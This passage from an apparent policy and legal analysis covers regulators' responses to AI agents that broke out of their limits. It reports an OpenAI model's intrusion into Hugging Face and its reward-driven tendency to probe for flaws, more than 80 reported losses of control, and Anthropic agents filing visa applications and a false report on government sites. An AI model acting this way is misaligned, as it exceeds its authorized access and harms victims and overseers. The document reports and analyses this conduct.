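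None of the three concerned an agent that exceeded its limits, so they are weak precedents for deleting OpenAI's research model. Its tendency to probe for flaws came from rewards in training, and no one has alleged that it came from unlawfully collected data. The argument for deletion would be stronger against a later model if OpenAI had trained it on transcripts containing Hugging Face's private code, because that model would be partly a product of the break-in, much as Everalbum's was a product of its users' photos.

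After a breach, a ban like the one on Rite Aid may be more useful than an order to delete. Regulators could forbid a company to run a certain kind of test for a fixed period, or until it had safeguards in place. A ban would address the conduct without destroying evidence, and regulators could check compliance from job records. Deletion is harder to check, though Everalbum had to confirm its deletions in a sworn statement.

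### What authorities have done since July

| Authority | What it may do | Known steps by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Evaluate a model, restrict it in the EU and fine its developer | Apparently no public measure over the intrusion |
| California's attorney general | Demand documents, and ask a court for penalties and orders | Subpoenas and a lawsuit against OpenAI |
| FTC | Demand documents, then sue or settle | An inquiry into several AI companies |
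| US Senate | Demand documents and testimony | A probe of OpenAI |
| Australian parliament | Question witnesses | A hearing |
| US administration | Use existing powers such as export controls | A temporary restriction on Claude Fable 5 in June, and an October instruction to developers |

The Hugging Face intrusion appears to have led to no order, fine or settlement by then. An FTC official confirmed the agency's inquiry to Reuters on September 30. Senator Josh Hawley had opened the Senate probe earlier that month. A Senate inquiry can embarrass a company and lead to legislation, but it cannot impose a fine or order changes to a model. Australia had a direct interest because OpenAI's models allegedly accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June.

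#### California's lawsuit

California has gone furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI in September, then sued on November 16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI, but over ChatGPT's alleged harm to children and adults rather than the company's agents.

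The suit relies on two older laws. The first, California's Unfair Competition Law, covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state alleges that OpenAI misled people about how safely it tests its models. The second, public nuisance law, covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that the danger from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value.

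In the opening of the complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies, but he does not rely on SB 53 there. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for failing to follow its published safety framework or for misleading the public about its compliance, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Such a claim would not depend on whether the intrusion was a critical safety incident. But SB 53 provides only for civil penalties, and Bonta also wants non-monetary remedies.

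According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is seeking court orders, the return of money or property obtained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. OpenAI has told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the maximum penalty would be $400,000. It could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who relied on one. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order changing how it tests models could matter more than either penalty.

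CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the July attack "only one of 80 known incidents". This could mislead, because the 80 are episodes that OpenAI reported as losses of control, and IBTimes UK points out that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial, but nobody outside the company can tell until OpenAI describes them.

The state says OpenAI has refused to do so. According to the complaint, the company answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to. If the state's account is right, METR obtained far more by invitation than California did using subpoenas. METR received about 1,300 transcripts in four weeks, while California had been seeking evidence for about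 two months. But METR had accepted limits on what it could ask and publish, and it was not preparing a lawsuit. The state may get more now, because a court can order OpenAI to hand over evidence.

No court had ruled on any of the claims when IBTimes UK published its report.

#### The October instruction

On October 9, the day Anthropic disclosed its models' activity on government websites, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to disclose incidents promptly and repair the damage. The call for prompt disclosure addressed a real problem, since Anthropic had not told the State Department about the agents' visa applications until October 8, and one of them dated from May.

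The Insider describes the instruction as an obligation on AI companies, and the instruction's wording supports that. According to TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa*, the statement called notifying victims and repairing harm a national-security duty, not an option, and warned that the government would not tolerate late reports. But TVN24 also cites Axios's observation that the statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

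A week later, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. There would be little need to consider it if the October 9 statement had already created an enforceable duty, so the instruction is best understood as a political demand. A company that ignored it would risk the administration's anger, but apparently no specific legal penalty. Clayton also said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." Legal responsibility depends on the statute and the facts, since many US hacking offences require intent.

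The task force wanted Anthropic to be fully transparent with both the public and the victims, but Anthropic said it had withheld the names of affected agencies at their request. Lawmakers writing a binding rule would have to decide whether such requests override the demand for public disclosure.

The administration has ways to make a company comply. The export controls it used against Claude Fable 5 in June had immediate legal force, but they concerned possible misuse of a product, not a breach by an agent. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) warns that such abrupt action could discourage foreign governments and companies from depending on American AI. It adds that Trump had recently delayed an executive order creating a voluntary reporting system for advanced models because he did not want to endanger the US lead over China.

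Clayton's task force has until about February 1, 2027, 120 days after October 4, to make its recommendations. If the federal government then makes reporting mandatory, California and New York could each accept compliance with the federal rule in place of their own, provided the federal rule is at least as strict. New York would still require a copy of every report.
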